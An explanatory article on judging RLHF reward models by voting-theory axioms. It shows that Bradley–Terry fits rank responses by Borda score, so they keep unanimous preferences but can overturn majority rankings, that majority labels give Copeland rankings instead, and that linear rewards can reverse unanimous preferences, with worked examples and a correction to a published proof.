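# Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency as axioms for reward learning from human comparisons

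## What does it mean to judge a reward model by voting axioms?

A reward model is a function that gives each response of an AI system a numerical score. Developers fit the function to people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the system to produce responses that score highly. People often disagree, and one score per response cannot match all their choices, so every method of fitting a reward model is also a method of combining preferences. Social choice theorists, who study voting and other collective decisions mathematically, judge such methods by axioms, which are precisely stated properties that a good method should have. Since 2020, researchers have tested reward models against two of these axioms. Pareto optimality (PO), also called unanimity, requires that if every person prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency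 (PMC) requires that if a single ranking of the responses agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores produce that ranking.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out step by step. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers assume a statistical model of how people choose, most often the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. In this model every response a has a score r(a), and the probability that an annotator prefers a to b depends only on the difference between their scores:

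P(a ≻ b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen over the other. An option that leads by 1 has a 73% probability, and one that leads by 3 has 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

There is a second way to write the same thing, and most of the theory uses it. Let n(a≻b) be the number of times annotators chose a over b. The likelihood of the data is the product, over all pairs, of P(a ≻ b) raised to the power n(a≻b). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns a maximum into a minimum. Since −ln P(a ≻ b) equals ln(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), the most likely scores are exactly those that minimise

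Σ n(a≻b) · ln(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

Maximising the likelihood is therefore the same as minimising the loss ℓ(x) = ln(1+e^x), summed over the comparisons, where x is the rejected response's score minus the chosen one's. The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3, 0.69 when the two tie and 3.05 when the chosen response trails by 3. It keeps falling as the lead grows but never reaches zero, so widening the lead reduces the loss slightly even when the scores already rank the pair correctly. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies loss-based rules, the whole family of methods that minimise a sum of this form, in which ln(1+e^x) is one of many choices of ℓ.

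The developer then uses the fitted scores to train the system. In the standard formulation that Halpern and colleagues give, the developer looks for the distribution π over responses that maximises the average reward r minus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the system's original distribution π_base. If the optimisation succeeds perfectly, π(y) is proportional to π_base(y) · exp(β r(y)). Suppose two responses were equally likely before training, and the first has a reward 0.1 higher than the second. After training, the first is 1.1 times as likely as the second if β = 1, and 20 times as likely if β = 30. Training therefore favours the response with the higher score, and a small error in the scores can lead to a large one in the system's behaviour.

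### The same task as an election

The Bradley–Terry model was designed to describe a single judge who perceives quality imperfectly and so sometimes picks the worse option by mistake. Pooled data from many people do not fit that description. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) discusses an earlier study that asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two patients should receive a kidney, then fitted one Bradley–Terry model to their pooled answers to help an algorithm prioritise patients. Pooling improves statistical accuracy, but, as Noothigattu and colleagues point out, it also undercuts the reason for using the model, which assumes one decision maker. If two workers disagree about whether age should count, neither has misread a true score. The fitted model still has to compromise between them, and maximising the likelihood does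 not by itself justify that compromise.

Ge and colleagues therefore restate the task as an election. The candidates are responses to a prompt. The voters are the people whose preferences the developer wants to combine, and each voter ranks all the candidates. The collection of these rankings is called the profile. The reward model is the result of the election, since it ranks the candidates from highest reward to lowest. Complete rankings are an idealisation, because real annotators compare only a few pairs each. This doesn't weaken the negative results in this field, since missing data can't explain why a method breaks an axiom when it has everyone's full ranking.

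*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each written principle in an AI developer's guidelines, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter that ranks responses by how well they meet it. Three principles will all agree on which of two responses is better far more often than a thousand human annotators will.

Let w(a≻b) be the share of voters who prefer a to b. A rule satisfies Pareto optimality (PO) if it ranks a above b whenever w(a≻b) = 1. A majority ranking places a above b exactly when w(a≻b) > 1/2. A profile has at most one such ranking and may have none. A rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency (PMC) if it outputs the majority ranking whenever that ranking exists and is feasible. Feasibility depends on the form of the reward, as the case of linear rewards below will explain.

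A profile from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* shows both axioms at work. Twenty-one voters rank four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D |
| 5 | A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ D |
| 7 | B ≻ D ≻ C ≻ A |
| 6 | C ≻ B ≻ D ≻ A |

All 21 voters prefer B to D, and they agree on no other pair. PO therefore requires only that B rank above D, which is true of 12 of the 24 possible rankings. PMC allows only C ≻ B ≻ D ≻ A, the ranking that agrees with every pairwise majority. C beats B by 11 votes to 10, D by 14 to 7 and A by 13 to 8. B beats D unanimously and A by 13 to 8, and D beats A by 13 to 8.

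Voting theory offers two scores that recur throughout the work on reward models. A candidate's Borda score is the average share of voters who prefer it to each of the other candidates. Its Copeland score is the number of other candidates that it beats by majority. On this profile they disagree:

| Candidate | Votes won against the other three | Borda score | Copeland score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
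| A | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 of 63 | 0.38 | 0 |
| B | 13 + 10 + 21 = 44 of 63 | 0.70 | 2 |
| C | 13 + 11 + 14 = 38 of 63 | 0.60 | 3 |
| D | 13 + 0 + 7 = 20 of 63 | 0.32 | 1 |

Ranking by Copeland score gives C ≻ B ≻ D ≻ A, the majority ranking. Ranking by Borda score gives B ≻ C ≻ A ≻ D, which keeps the unanimous preference for B over D but reverses the majority preference on two other pairs. B ranks above C because its unanimous win over D outweighs its one-vote loss to C, and A ranks above D because D wins no votes against B. This matters for AI because a Bradley–Terry fit with a separate, unconstrained score for each response ranks by Borda score.

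Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. In the simplest case, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, three voters have the rankings A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model cannot reproduce this Condorcet cycle because its scores order the options from highest to lowest, so any set of scores must go against at least one of the three majorities. PMC places no constraint on the outcome in this case because there is no majority ranking.

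### Why some rankings are out of reach

An ordinary election can produce any ranking of the candidates. A reward model is more limited because it has to score responses that nobody has compared. It computes each score from features of the response, so the scores of different responses can't be set independently.

The theory mostly covers the simplest case, a linear reward. Each candidate c has a fixed list of numbers x_c, its feature vector, and the reward is the inner product r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Fitting the model means choosing the weights θ. A developer can build something close to this by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, using the remaining network's output for a response as the feature vector, and fitting a linear function on top. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the features along with the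 last layer, so the linear model is a special case that is easy to analyse.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the smallest example of what linearity rules out. Three candidates lie on a line, with a at 0, b at 1 and c at 2. A linear reward has a single weight θ, so their rewards are 0, θ and 2θ. If θ is positive, the ranking is c ≻ b ≻ a. If θ is negative, it is a ≻ b ≻ c. If θ is zero, all three tie. The other four of the six possible rankings without ties are unobtainable, because b's reward is always the average of the other two, so b can't rank first or last. If the one feature were length, the reward could favour long answers or short ones, but never the answer of medium length.

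A ranking is feasible if some linear reward produces it without ties. If b moves off the line, so that the three candidates form a triangle in a plane, all six rankings become feasible, because a linear reward can then produce any differences between the three scores. With more candidates in the plane, some rankings are infeasible again. Each pair of candidates divides the possible weight vectors into those that favour one and those that favour the other. Ten candidates with two features each form 45 pairs, which give at most 45 dividing lines through the origin. These lines cut the plane of weight vectors into at most 90 wedges, and each wedge yields one ranking, so at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are feasible.

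PO can still always be satisfied if every voter's own ranking is feasible, as Ge and colleagues assume, because any single voter's ranking agrees with every unanimous preference.

The majority ranking has no such guarantee. Ge and colleagues show this with seven candidates in three dimensions. Six of them sit one unit from the origin, in the positive and negative directions along each axis, and the seventh, a*, sits at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Suppose three voters have the weights (1, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 1). Each voter gives a reward of 1 to a different favourite, 0.325 to a* and at most 0.2 to everything else, so all three rank a* second. At least two of the three voters prefer a* to any rival, and the majority ranking exists and puts a* first. No linear reward can do the same. The reward of a* is a quarter of the sum of the three weights, which is at most three quarters of the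 largest absolute weight, and one of the six candidates on the axes always has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight.

This is why PMC includes the words "if feasible". Without them, every linear rule would fail the axiom on such a profile, and the failure would reflect the features more than the rule. Nasipuri and colleagues state PMC without this condition, but they also add a separate correction to each candidate's reward, which makes every ranking feasible.

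### Why Arrow's theorem does not settle the matter

Arrow's theorem may make the search for good axioms seem hopeless. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining voters' rankings can meet five reasonable-looking conditions when there are more than two alternatives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states them, the rule must accept every possible combination of voters' rankings, always return a ranking (perhaps with ties), respect unanimous strict preferences, and have no dictator, meaning no voter whose strict preferences always prevail. It must also satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the collective order of a and b may depend only on how the voters order a and b. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied this theorem and a related one by Amartya Sen about individual rights to RLHF, and concluded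 that no democratic procedure can align an AI system with everybody.

PO and PMC are compatible when every ranking is allowed, because ranking candidates by Copeland score satisfies both. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out. PO is one of its conditions, but PMC is not, and neither axiom includes independence of irrelevant alternatives. For PO, suppose every voter prefers a to b. Then any voter who prefers b to some third candidate also prefers a to that candidate, so a beats b and everything that b beats, and its Copeland score is higher by at least one. For PMC, suppose a majority ranking exists. The top candidate beats all the others, the next beats all but one, and so on, so the Copeland scores reproduce the ranking exactly.

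Copeland violates independence, as two small profiles show. In Condorcet's cycle each candidate beats one other, so all three tie with a Copeland score of 1. Now let the same three voters hold the rankings B ≻ A ≻ C, C ≻ A ≻ B and B ≻ C ≻ A. The first voter still prefers A to C, and the other two still prefer C to A. But B now beats both rivals, C beats only A, and A beats nobody, so C moves from a tie with A to a place above it. Borda also moves C from a tie with A to a place above it. Anyone who considers independence essential will reject both methods, and the part of Mishra's argument that rests on Arrow then holds, but that part gives no reason to think that PO and PMC conflict.

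PMC applies only when some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. A stronger axiom that always required the output to follow the majority on every pair would be impossible to satisfy when the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Linear rewards raise a different problem. The ranking by Copeland score may be infeasible, in which case the rule must output another ranking, which may not respect unanimity.

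### How the idea developed

Before 2020, voting theorists had asked whether maximum-likelihood methods satisfy axioms, but mainly for data in which each voter submits a full ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues asked the same question about models such as Bradley–Terry, fitted to pairwise comparisons, which are the more usual form of data. They gave every alternative its own free score and tested four properties. The method satisfied a version of Pareto efficiency, as well as monotonicity, which means that an extra vote for a over b can only help a and harm b. It failed PMC and separability, which requires that if the method ranks a above b on each of two datasets, it also does so on the combined dataset. They thought the two failed properties were less universally desirable, so they took the results as support for the method on the whole.

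Ge and colleagues added the features, working from September 2023 to May 2024, when many other papers on voting theory and RLHF were appearing. Once rewards had to be linear, Bradley–Terry fitting violated PO as well as PMC. They named this setting linear social choice and designed a rule based on Copeland scores that satisfies both axioms. Three 2026 publications continue this work. Halpern and colleagues surveyed the wider field in June. In October, Nasipuri and colleagues measured how far a reward must depart from linearity to meet the axioms. Hollender and Kraiczy, in a paper last revised in November, kept loss-based training and looked for ways to restore unanimity, either by making the reward model more flexible or by changing which comparisons it learns from.

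## Which axioms does Bradley–Terry satisfy when each response has its own score?

When every voter ranks every candidate and each candidate has its own free score, Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies Pareto optimality but fails pairwise majority consistency. Both results hold because the fitted scores rank the candidates in the same order as their Borda scores.

### Why the fit ranks candidates by Borda score

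Suppose there are m candidates and the data contain every voter's preference on every pair. Dividing the loss by the number of voters does not change which scores minimise it, so the fit minimises

L(r) = Σ w(a≻b) · ln(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different candidates. Write σ(x) for the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The model's probability that a voter prefers a to b is then σ(r(a) − r(b)).

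Now raise one candidate's score, r(a), very slightly. Only the pairs that include a contribute to the change in the loss. For a given rival b there are two such terms. The voters who prefer a contribute a derivative of −w(a≻b) · (1 − σ(r(a) − r(b))), and the voters who prefer b contribute w(b≻a) · σ(r(a) − r(b)). Since the two shares add up to 1, the derivatives add up to

σ(r(a) − r(b)) − w(a≻b),

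which is the model's probability minus the actual share. At the minimum, these differences must sum to zero over all of a's rivals:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ w(a≻b), summing over every b other than a.

The right-hand side is a's Borda score multiplied by m − 1, and the left-hand side is the model's prediction of the same quantity. The fitted model may mispredict every individual pair, but each candidate's average predicted win rate against the others must match its average in the data.

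It remains to show that a higher average goes with a higher score. Add 1/2 to both sides, as if each candidate also faced itself and tied. Because σ(0) = 1/2, the left-hand side becomes a sum over all m candidates, including a. Define f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(b)), summing over all of them. This function is the same whichever candidate we started from, and it rises strictly with t. The equation now reads

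f(r(a)) = (m − 1) · Borda(a) + 1/2,

so one candidate has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The equation between predicted and actual wins is almost a century old. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results, then through Bradley and Terry and several later rediscoveries, all of which assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true. *Relationships Between Borda Voting and Zermelo Ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated the result about rankings in nearly its present form, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) restated it for RLHF. The proof doesn't assume that voters follow the model, so it applies to people who simply disagree.

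The proof assumes that some finite set of scores minimises the loss, which isn't always true. If every voter puts a first, raising a's score always reduces the loss further. Noothigattu and colleagues show that, with complete data, a finite fit exists if and only if a chain of recorded wins leads from every candidate to every other. Otherwise the candidates fall into tiers, with every voter preferring anything in a higher tier to anything in a lower one, and minimising the loss pushes the tiers' scores apart without limit. The order is still the Borda order. Adding a small penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(a)², makes the scores finite. It also keeps the order, because it only adds λt to f(t), which is still increasing.

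### Why unanimity survives

Suppose every voter prefers a to b. As in the argument for Copeland, a then wins at least as large a share of votes as b against every third candidate. Since a also wins every vote against b, the sum of a's shares is higher than b's by at least 1. So a has the higher Borda score, and PO holds.

Noothigattu and colleagues had already proved a version of this without using Borda. They showed that if, in the data, a beats b head to head and has more wins and fewer losses than b against every third alternative, then maximum likelihood never scores b above a. If b did have the higher score, swapping the two scores would give the higher score to the alternative with the better record and make the data more likely, so the original scores could not have maximized the likelihood. This proof requires only that the probability of winning rises with the score difference, so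 it also covers the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one.

Their theorem allows some pairs to have more comparisons than others, but when the counts are very uneven, unanimity among the voters does not guarantee its condition. Suppose ten voters all rank a directly above b. Four of them rank both above c, six rank both above d, and they split evenly between c and d. Suppose also that the dataset has thousands of comparisons of a with c, c with d, and d with b, but only a handful of any other pair. The fit places a about 0.41 below c, c level with d, and b about 0.41 above d, so b outranks a even though every voter prefers a. When each response has its own score, the fit respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons are complete, or at least reasonably even.

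### Why the majority ranking can lose

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how PMC fails. Five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats both red and green by 3 votes to 2, and red beats green by 5 to 0, so the majority ranking is blue, red, green. But the Borda ranking puts red first, because red wins 7 votes across its two comparisons, against 6 for blue and 2 for green.

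Solving the equations above, with blue's score fixed at 0, gives red about 0.31 and green about −1.24. The fitted model misjudges all three pairs:

| Pair | Share of voters | Fitted probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |

Blue's actual shares add up to 120%, and so do its fitted probabilities. Red's actual shares (40% and 100%) and fitted probabilities (58% and 82%) both add up to 140%. The fit matches these totals, but only by predicting that most people prefer red to blue, when most prefer blue. After ideal training with β = 10, a system that used to give the two answers equally often would answer red 21 times as often as blue.

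Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They generated 2,048 comparisons, each by drawing two colours and one random member of this population. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained the language model to maximise the reward. The language model answered red with probability close to 1. When they removed green from the options and repeated the experiment, it answered blue.

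Whether red or blue comes first depends on how often green is the comparison response, even though nobody ranks green first. Without green, the fit puts blue ahead by ln(3/2), or about 0.41. Halpern and colleagues define a response's Borda score as the probability that it is preferred to a randomly drawn comparison response. By that definition, red comes first if green makes up more than a fifth of the drawn responses, and blue does if green makes up less. Borda is also sensitive to near-duplicates because its scores depend on the pool of responses.

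Red may not be a bad answer, since nobody ranks it last, while two of the five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as generally favouring responses that hold up against many alternatives and marking down polarising ones. PMC doesn't allow this compromise when a majority ranking exists. The example therefore shows that the fit violates PMC, but not that red is the wrong choice.

The failure occurs because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe this group of voters, not because the data are noisy. If voters followed the model, a would win more than half the votes against b exactly when its true score was higher, and the fit would recover the majority ranking. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves the matching result for the top candidate. In the model, the odds of blue over green equal the odds of blue over red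 times the odds of red over green. All five voters prefer red to green, so the odds of red over green are infinite and blue should also beat green unanimously. Yet blue wins only three votes against green, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

### Do unequal numbers of comparisons cause the failure?

Noothigattu and colleagues were the first to show that maximum-likelihood fits of this kind can fail PMC. In their example, a beats b by 3 comparisons to 2 and beats c by 3 to 2, while b beats c by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is a, b, c, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts b first, with scores of 0 for a, about 0.32 for b and about −1.26 for c. They explained the reversal by adding wins for b over c one at a time, each of which raises b's score and lowers c's, until b passes a. They also proved that the same reversal can happen with any model in a large class that includes Thurstone–Mosteller,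 so replacing the logistic curve with a normal one does not prevent it.

In this dataset, the pair b and c has 11 comparisons and the other pairs have 5 each. Ge and colleagues therefore argued that the result depends strongly on varying the number of comparisons across pairs. But the result doesn't require this variation, since it also occurs with the five voters, who each compare every pair once.

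With three candidates and equal numbers there is a simple test, which follows from comparing Borda scores. Call the candidates top, middle and bottom according to the majority ranking, and let a margin be the percentage of voters on the winning side minus the percentage on the losing side. The fit puts middle above top if

middle's margin over bottom > 2 × (top's margin over middle) + top's margin over bottom.

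For the five voters, the inequality is 100 > 2 × 20 + 20. The original example by Noothigattu and colleagues also satisfies it if each pair gets equal weight, because b's margin over c is 82 points and the right-hand side is again 60. The lopsided preference therefore causes the reversal even when the sampling is even.

The test also explains a simulation result from Noothigattu and colleagues. They drew the three majority shares uniformly between 50% and 100%, and Bradley–Terry violated PMC in 16.6% of cases (Thurstone–Mosteller in 17.8%). When each pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry scores middle above top with probability 1/12, and bottom above middle with the same probability. The two can't happen together, so the exact rate is one in six. The violations are therefore not confined to a few contrived profiles, but this rate doesn't estimate how often deployed reward models overrule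 a majority, because real annotators' preferences do not follow a uniform distribution.

### One label per comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the most direct defence of standard practice in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They argue that RLHF works well despite failing so many voting axioms because it satisfies PMC on the kind of data that developers collect. They assume that exactly one labeller compares each pair of different responses to a prompt. Different labellers may handle different pairs, and even a single labeller's choices may form a cycle. The paper justifies using one labeller per pair by cost, since a second label on every comparison would double the labelling cost.

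Under this assumption every share w(a≻b) is either 0 or 1. If the labels are consistent with some ranking, scores in that order can bring the total loss arbitrarily close to zero as the gaps between them grow. Any other order contradicts at least one label, so its total loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The fit must therefore return the ranking, and PMC holds. No finite set of scores is optimal, since widening the gaps always lowers the loss, so the result applies to the order that training approaches. If the labels form a cycle, PMC imposes no requirement.

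The theorem is correct, but its majority on each pair is just one person. Suppose an independently drawn member of the five-person group labels each pair of colours. Everyone prefers red to green, so that label is always the same, and the labels on the other two pairs each favour blue with probability 60%. The labels match the group's majority ranking in 36% of datasets and put red first in 40%. In the remaining 24% they form a cycle, and the fit gives all three colours the same score. PMC holds for the recorded labels in every dataset, including the 64% where the fit does not return the group's majority ranking.

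The majority is even smaller in the practice that Xiao and colleagues cite. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions describes asking a labeller to rank four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. If only one labeller ranks all the responses to a prompt, and does so consistently, reproducing the "majority" ranking means reproducing that person's opinion.

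Treating each prompt separately is also a problem because a reward model scores responses to many prompts with shared parameters. If thousands of prompts raise nearly the same question and a different person labels each one, the model has to average over their answers unless it memorises every prompt. The shares are then roughly 60%, 60% and 100% again, and the Borda result returns. In the Gemma experiment, which is the extreme case, each record came from a single random voter, but all 2,048 records shared one prompt, so each pair of colours appeared nearly 700 times, and red won.

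Xiao and colleagues also report that the fit fails PO under their assumption. This failure is less serious than it sounds, because they count a pair as unanimous if all its existing labels agree, so a pair with only one label is always unanimous. If three pairs have one label each and those labels form a cycle, all three pairs are unanimous and no ranking can agree with all of them. Noothigattu and colleagues considered this version of the axiom in 2020 and rejected it as too strict. Xiao and colleagues' appendix more accurately calls PO ill-defined in this setting.

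So the theorem doesn't do much to explain why RLHF works. It shows that the fit is faithful to a consistent set of labels, but it doesn't show whether those labels represent the population. Xiao and colleagues concede part of this. They call the agreement with PMC largely incidental, because it is a by-product of limited budgets and could disappear once developers collect several labels per comparison.

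### Replacing votes with majority labels

For data with several labels per comparison, Xiao and colleagues propose a small change to the loss. Take a vote on each pair, keep only the winner, and fit the model to the winners:

Σ 1[w(a≻b) > 1/2] · ln(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))),

where the bracket equals 1 if a majority prefers a to b and 0 otherwise. The earlier proof carries over with one substitution. Each share w(a≻b) becomes 1 or 0, so the sum of a's shares becomes the number of rivals that a beats by majority. That number is a's Copeland score, and the fit now ranks by Copeland instead of Borda. With complete rankings and no tied pairs it satisfies both PO and PMC. For the five voters the Copeland scores are 2 for blue, 1 for red and 0 for green, which restores the majority's order.

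The guarantee depends on free scores. With a linear reward, a loss built on majority labels still satisfies PMC but can violate PO.

Xiao and colleagues handle tied votes by assuming an odd number of labellers or breaking ties arbitrarily, but arbitrary tie-breaking can violate PO. Let one voter rank a, b, c, d and another rank c, d, a, b. Both prefer a to b and c to d, and they split on the other four pairs. If those ties are broken by coin flips, c and d might both beat a while b beats both c and d. Then b has a Copeland score of 2 and a has only 1, so the fit ranks b above a even though both voters prefer a. Recording a tie as half a win for each side avoids this, because a then gets 2 and b gets 1.

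Majority labels also discard the size of each majority. Red's 5–0 win over green and blue's 3–2 win over red are recorded the same way. Because the three labels are consistent, no finite scores minimise the loss. The gap between blue and red then depends on when training stops or how strongly the developer penalises large scores, not on how many people prefer blue. PMC concerns only the order of the scores, but the trained system's behaviour depends on the gap.

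Accounts differ on how common it is to aggregate annotators' votes. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent alignment projects deliberately reduce the votes to a single majority label and treat the remaining disagreement as noise. Xiao and colleagues treat one label per comparison as the norm and say that some studies assume aggregated labels. A developer who aggregates votes has chosen Copeland over Borda, perhaps without meaning to choose a voting rule.

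The majority label from a small panel can also differ from the majority view of the population. In a large population split like the five voters, 60% prefer blue to red. A majority of annotators picks blue 65% of the time in a random panel of three and 68% of the time in a panel of five, and it takes a panel of about a hundred to reach 98%. Suppose a developer collects such labels on many similar prompts and the reward model averages over them. With panels of three, the label shares are 65% for blue over red, 65% for blue over green and 100% for red over green, so red still has the highest average. With panels of five, blue has the highest average.

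## How can a linear reward reverse a unanimous preference?

When each response has its own score, a Bradley–Terry fit to complete data respects every unanimous preference. A linear reward can't adjust each score separately, because changing one feature's weight moves the score of every response that has some of that feature. Ge and colleagues proved that this restriction can make the fit rank one response above another that every voter prefers.

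Their Theorem 3.1 concerns rules that choose the linear reward minimising Σ n(a≻b) · ℓ(r(b) − r(a)), where ℓ is a nonnegative loss. Any such rule violates both PO and PMC on some profile if ℓ meets two conditions:

- ℓ takes a value below ℓ(0) somewhere.
- ℓ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

A convex function never rises above the straight line between any two points on its graph, and a strictly convex one has no straight stretches. If ℓ never fell below ℓ(0), setting every weight to zero would minimise the total loss, so the model would learn nothing from training. In the table, x is the rejected response's score minus the chosen one's.

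| Loss | ℓ(x) | Does the theorem apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry (cross-entropy) | ln(1 + e^x) | Yes |
| Exponential | e^x | Yes |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 + x) | Yes. It has straight stretches but never decreases |
| Squared | (1 + x)² | Yes. It decreases at first but is strictly convex |
| ReLU | max(0, x) | No. Equal scores already minimise it |
| Count of reversed preferences | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | No. It is not convex |

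The theorem guarantees at least one failure for each of these losses but does not estimate how often failures happen. The failure occurs even under favourable conditions: every voter ranks every candidate, every pair gets the same number of votes, and each voter's ranking comes from a linear reward.

### Three candidates and an unused feature

The proof starts with three candidates in a plane, a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). A share p of the voters, more than half, ranks a ≻ b ≻ c. The rest rank them in the opposite order. With weights θ = (θ₁, θ₂), the rewards are

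r(a) = 2θ₁ + θ₂, r(b) = θ₁ + θ₂, r(c) = 0.

Two weights are enough to give a and b any rewards at all, so we can find the best rewards first and work out the weights afterwards. All three pairs have the same split of votes. If the majority's choice leads by t, a pair contributes

g(t) = p · ln(1 + e^(−t)) + (1 − p) · ln(1 + e^t)

to the Bradley–Terry loss, after dividing by the number of voters. The total is g(r(a) − r(b)) + g(r(a)) + g(r(b)). The derivative of g is σ(t) − p, where σ is the logistic function, so setting the derivatives with respect to r(a) and r(b) to zero gives

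σ(r(a) − r(b)) + σ(r(a)) = 2p,

σ(r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)).

By the second equation, b's lead over c equals a's lead over b. Call this lead x. Then r(b) = x and r(a) = 2x, and the first equation becomes

σ(x) + σ(2x) = 2p.

The first weight is θ₁ = r(a) − r(b) = x, and the second is θ₂ = r(b) − θ₁ = 0. With p = 0.6, the equation gives x ≈ 0.27, so the fitted weights are θ ≈ (0.27, 0), and the rewards are 0.54 for a, 0.27 for b and 0 for c.

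Since 60% prefer a to b and 60% prefer b to c, the fit makes the two gaps in reward equal. The candidates are already equally spaced on the first feature, at 2, 1 and 0. The second feature is the same for a and b, so any weight on it would change only the gap between b and c, and the fit therefore gives it a weight of zero.

### Adding a pair that everyone agrees on

Ge and colleagues then place a near-copy beside each candidate, a′ at (2 − ε, 1), b′ at (1 − ε, 1) and c′ at (−ε, δε). Here ε is a small distance and δ is a number between 0 and 1. The majority now ranks

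a ≻ a′ ≻ b ≻ b′ ≻ c′ ≻ c,

and the minority ranks

c′ ≻ c ≻ b′ ≻ b ≻ a′ ≻ a.

The two groups disagree about 14 of the 15 pairs. The exception is c′ and c, where everyone prefers c′.

Under any linear reward, c′ leads c by ε(δθ₂ − θ₁), which is positive only if δθ₂ > θ₁. The three-candidate fit has θ₁ ≈ 0.27 and θ₂ = 0, so c′ trails by about 0.27ε. The remaining step is to show that adding the copies does not change the weights enough to put c′ ahead.

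Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and p = 0.6. Solving the Bradley–Terry equations for all six candidates gives θ ≈ (0.22, 0.09). The table compares the fitted rewards with those of a majority voter with weights (1, 4) and a minority voter with weights (−1, 0).

| Candidate | Features | Majority voter | Minority voter | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
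| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.018 |

The fitted model predicts that 49.6% of voters prefer c′ to c, when all of them do. This violates PO.

The fit also violates PMC. The majority voters share one ranking and make up more than half the electorate, so their ranking matches the majority preference on every pair. The weights (1, 4) produce this ranking, so it is feasible and PMC requires the fit to return it. The fit agrees with it on 14 pairs but reverses the remaining one, the only pair on which all voters agree.

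The general proof avoids solving for six candidates by starting at ε = 0, where each copy sits exactly on its original. Every comparison among a, b and c then occurs four times, once for each choice of original or copy on either side. The three comparisons of a candidate with its own copy always cost ℓ(0), whatever the weights. So

six-candidate loss at ε = 0 = 4 × (three-candidate loss) + 3ℓ(0),

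and the same weights minimise both. For Bradley–Terry they are (x, 0), where δθ₂ − θ₁ is negative.

The loss changes continuously with both ε and the weights. Because voters disagree, very large weights would make the loss on some disputed pair very large, so the search can be limited to a bounded region. Berge's maximum theorem, a standard result about how the solutions of an optimisation problem respond to small changes, then implies that the best weights for small positive ε are close to the best weights for ε = 0. If they are close enough, δθ₂ − θ₁ is still negative, and c′ still scores below c. Every set of weights that ranks c′ above c then has a strictly higher loss than the best weights, so the result does not depend on how the rule breaks ties.

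With δ = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the reversal still occurs at ε = 0.2 but not at ε = 0.3, so ε does not have to be tiny.

### A slip in the printed proof

In the published proof, the majority voters have weights (1, 1), which do not produce their stated ranking. The weights should be (1, 4). With weights (1, 1), the reward of c′ is −ε + δε, or −(1 − δ)ε. This is negative because δ < 1, so such a voter would prefer c to c′. A footnote in the paper lists the reward without the minus sign. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof has an incorrect θ and that correcting it establishes the theorem.

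The weights (1, 2/δ) work. They give c′ a reward of −ε + 2ε = ε, just above c's reward of zero. The rewards of a, a′, b and b′ are 2/δ + 2, 2/δ + 2 − ε, 2/δ + 1 and 2/δ + 1 − ε, so these four are in the right order and above c′ whenever ε is less than 1. The repair matters most for PMC, which applies only if the majority's ranking is feasible. It doesn't change the fit, because the loss depends on the voters' rankings and not on the weights that produce them.

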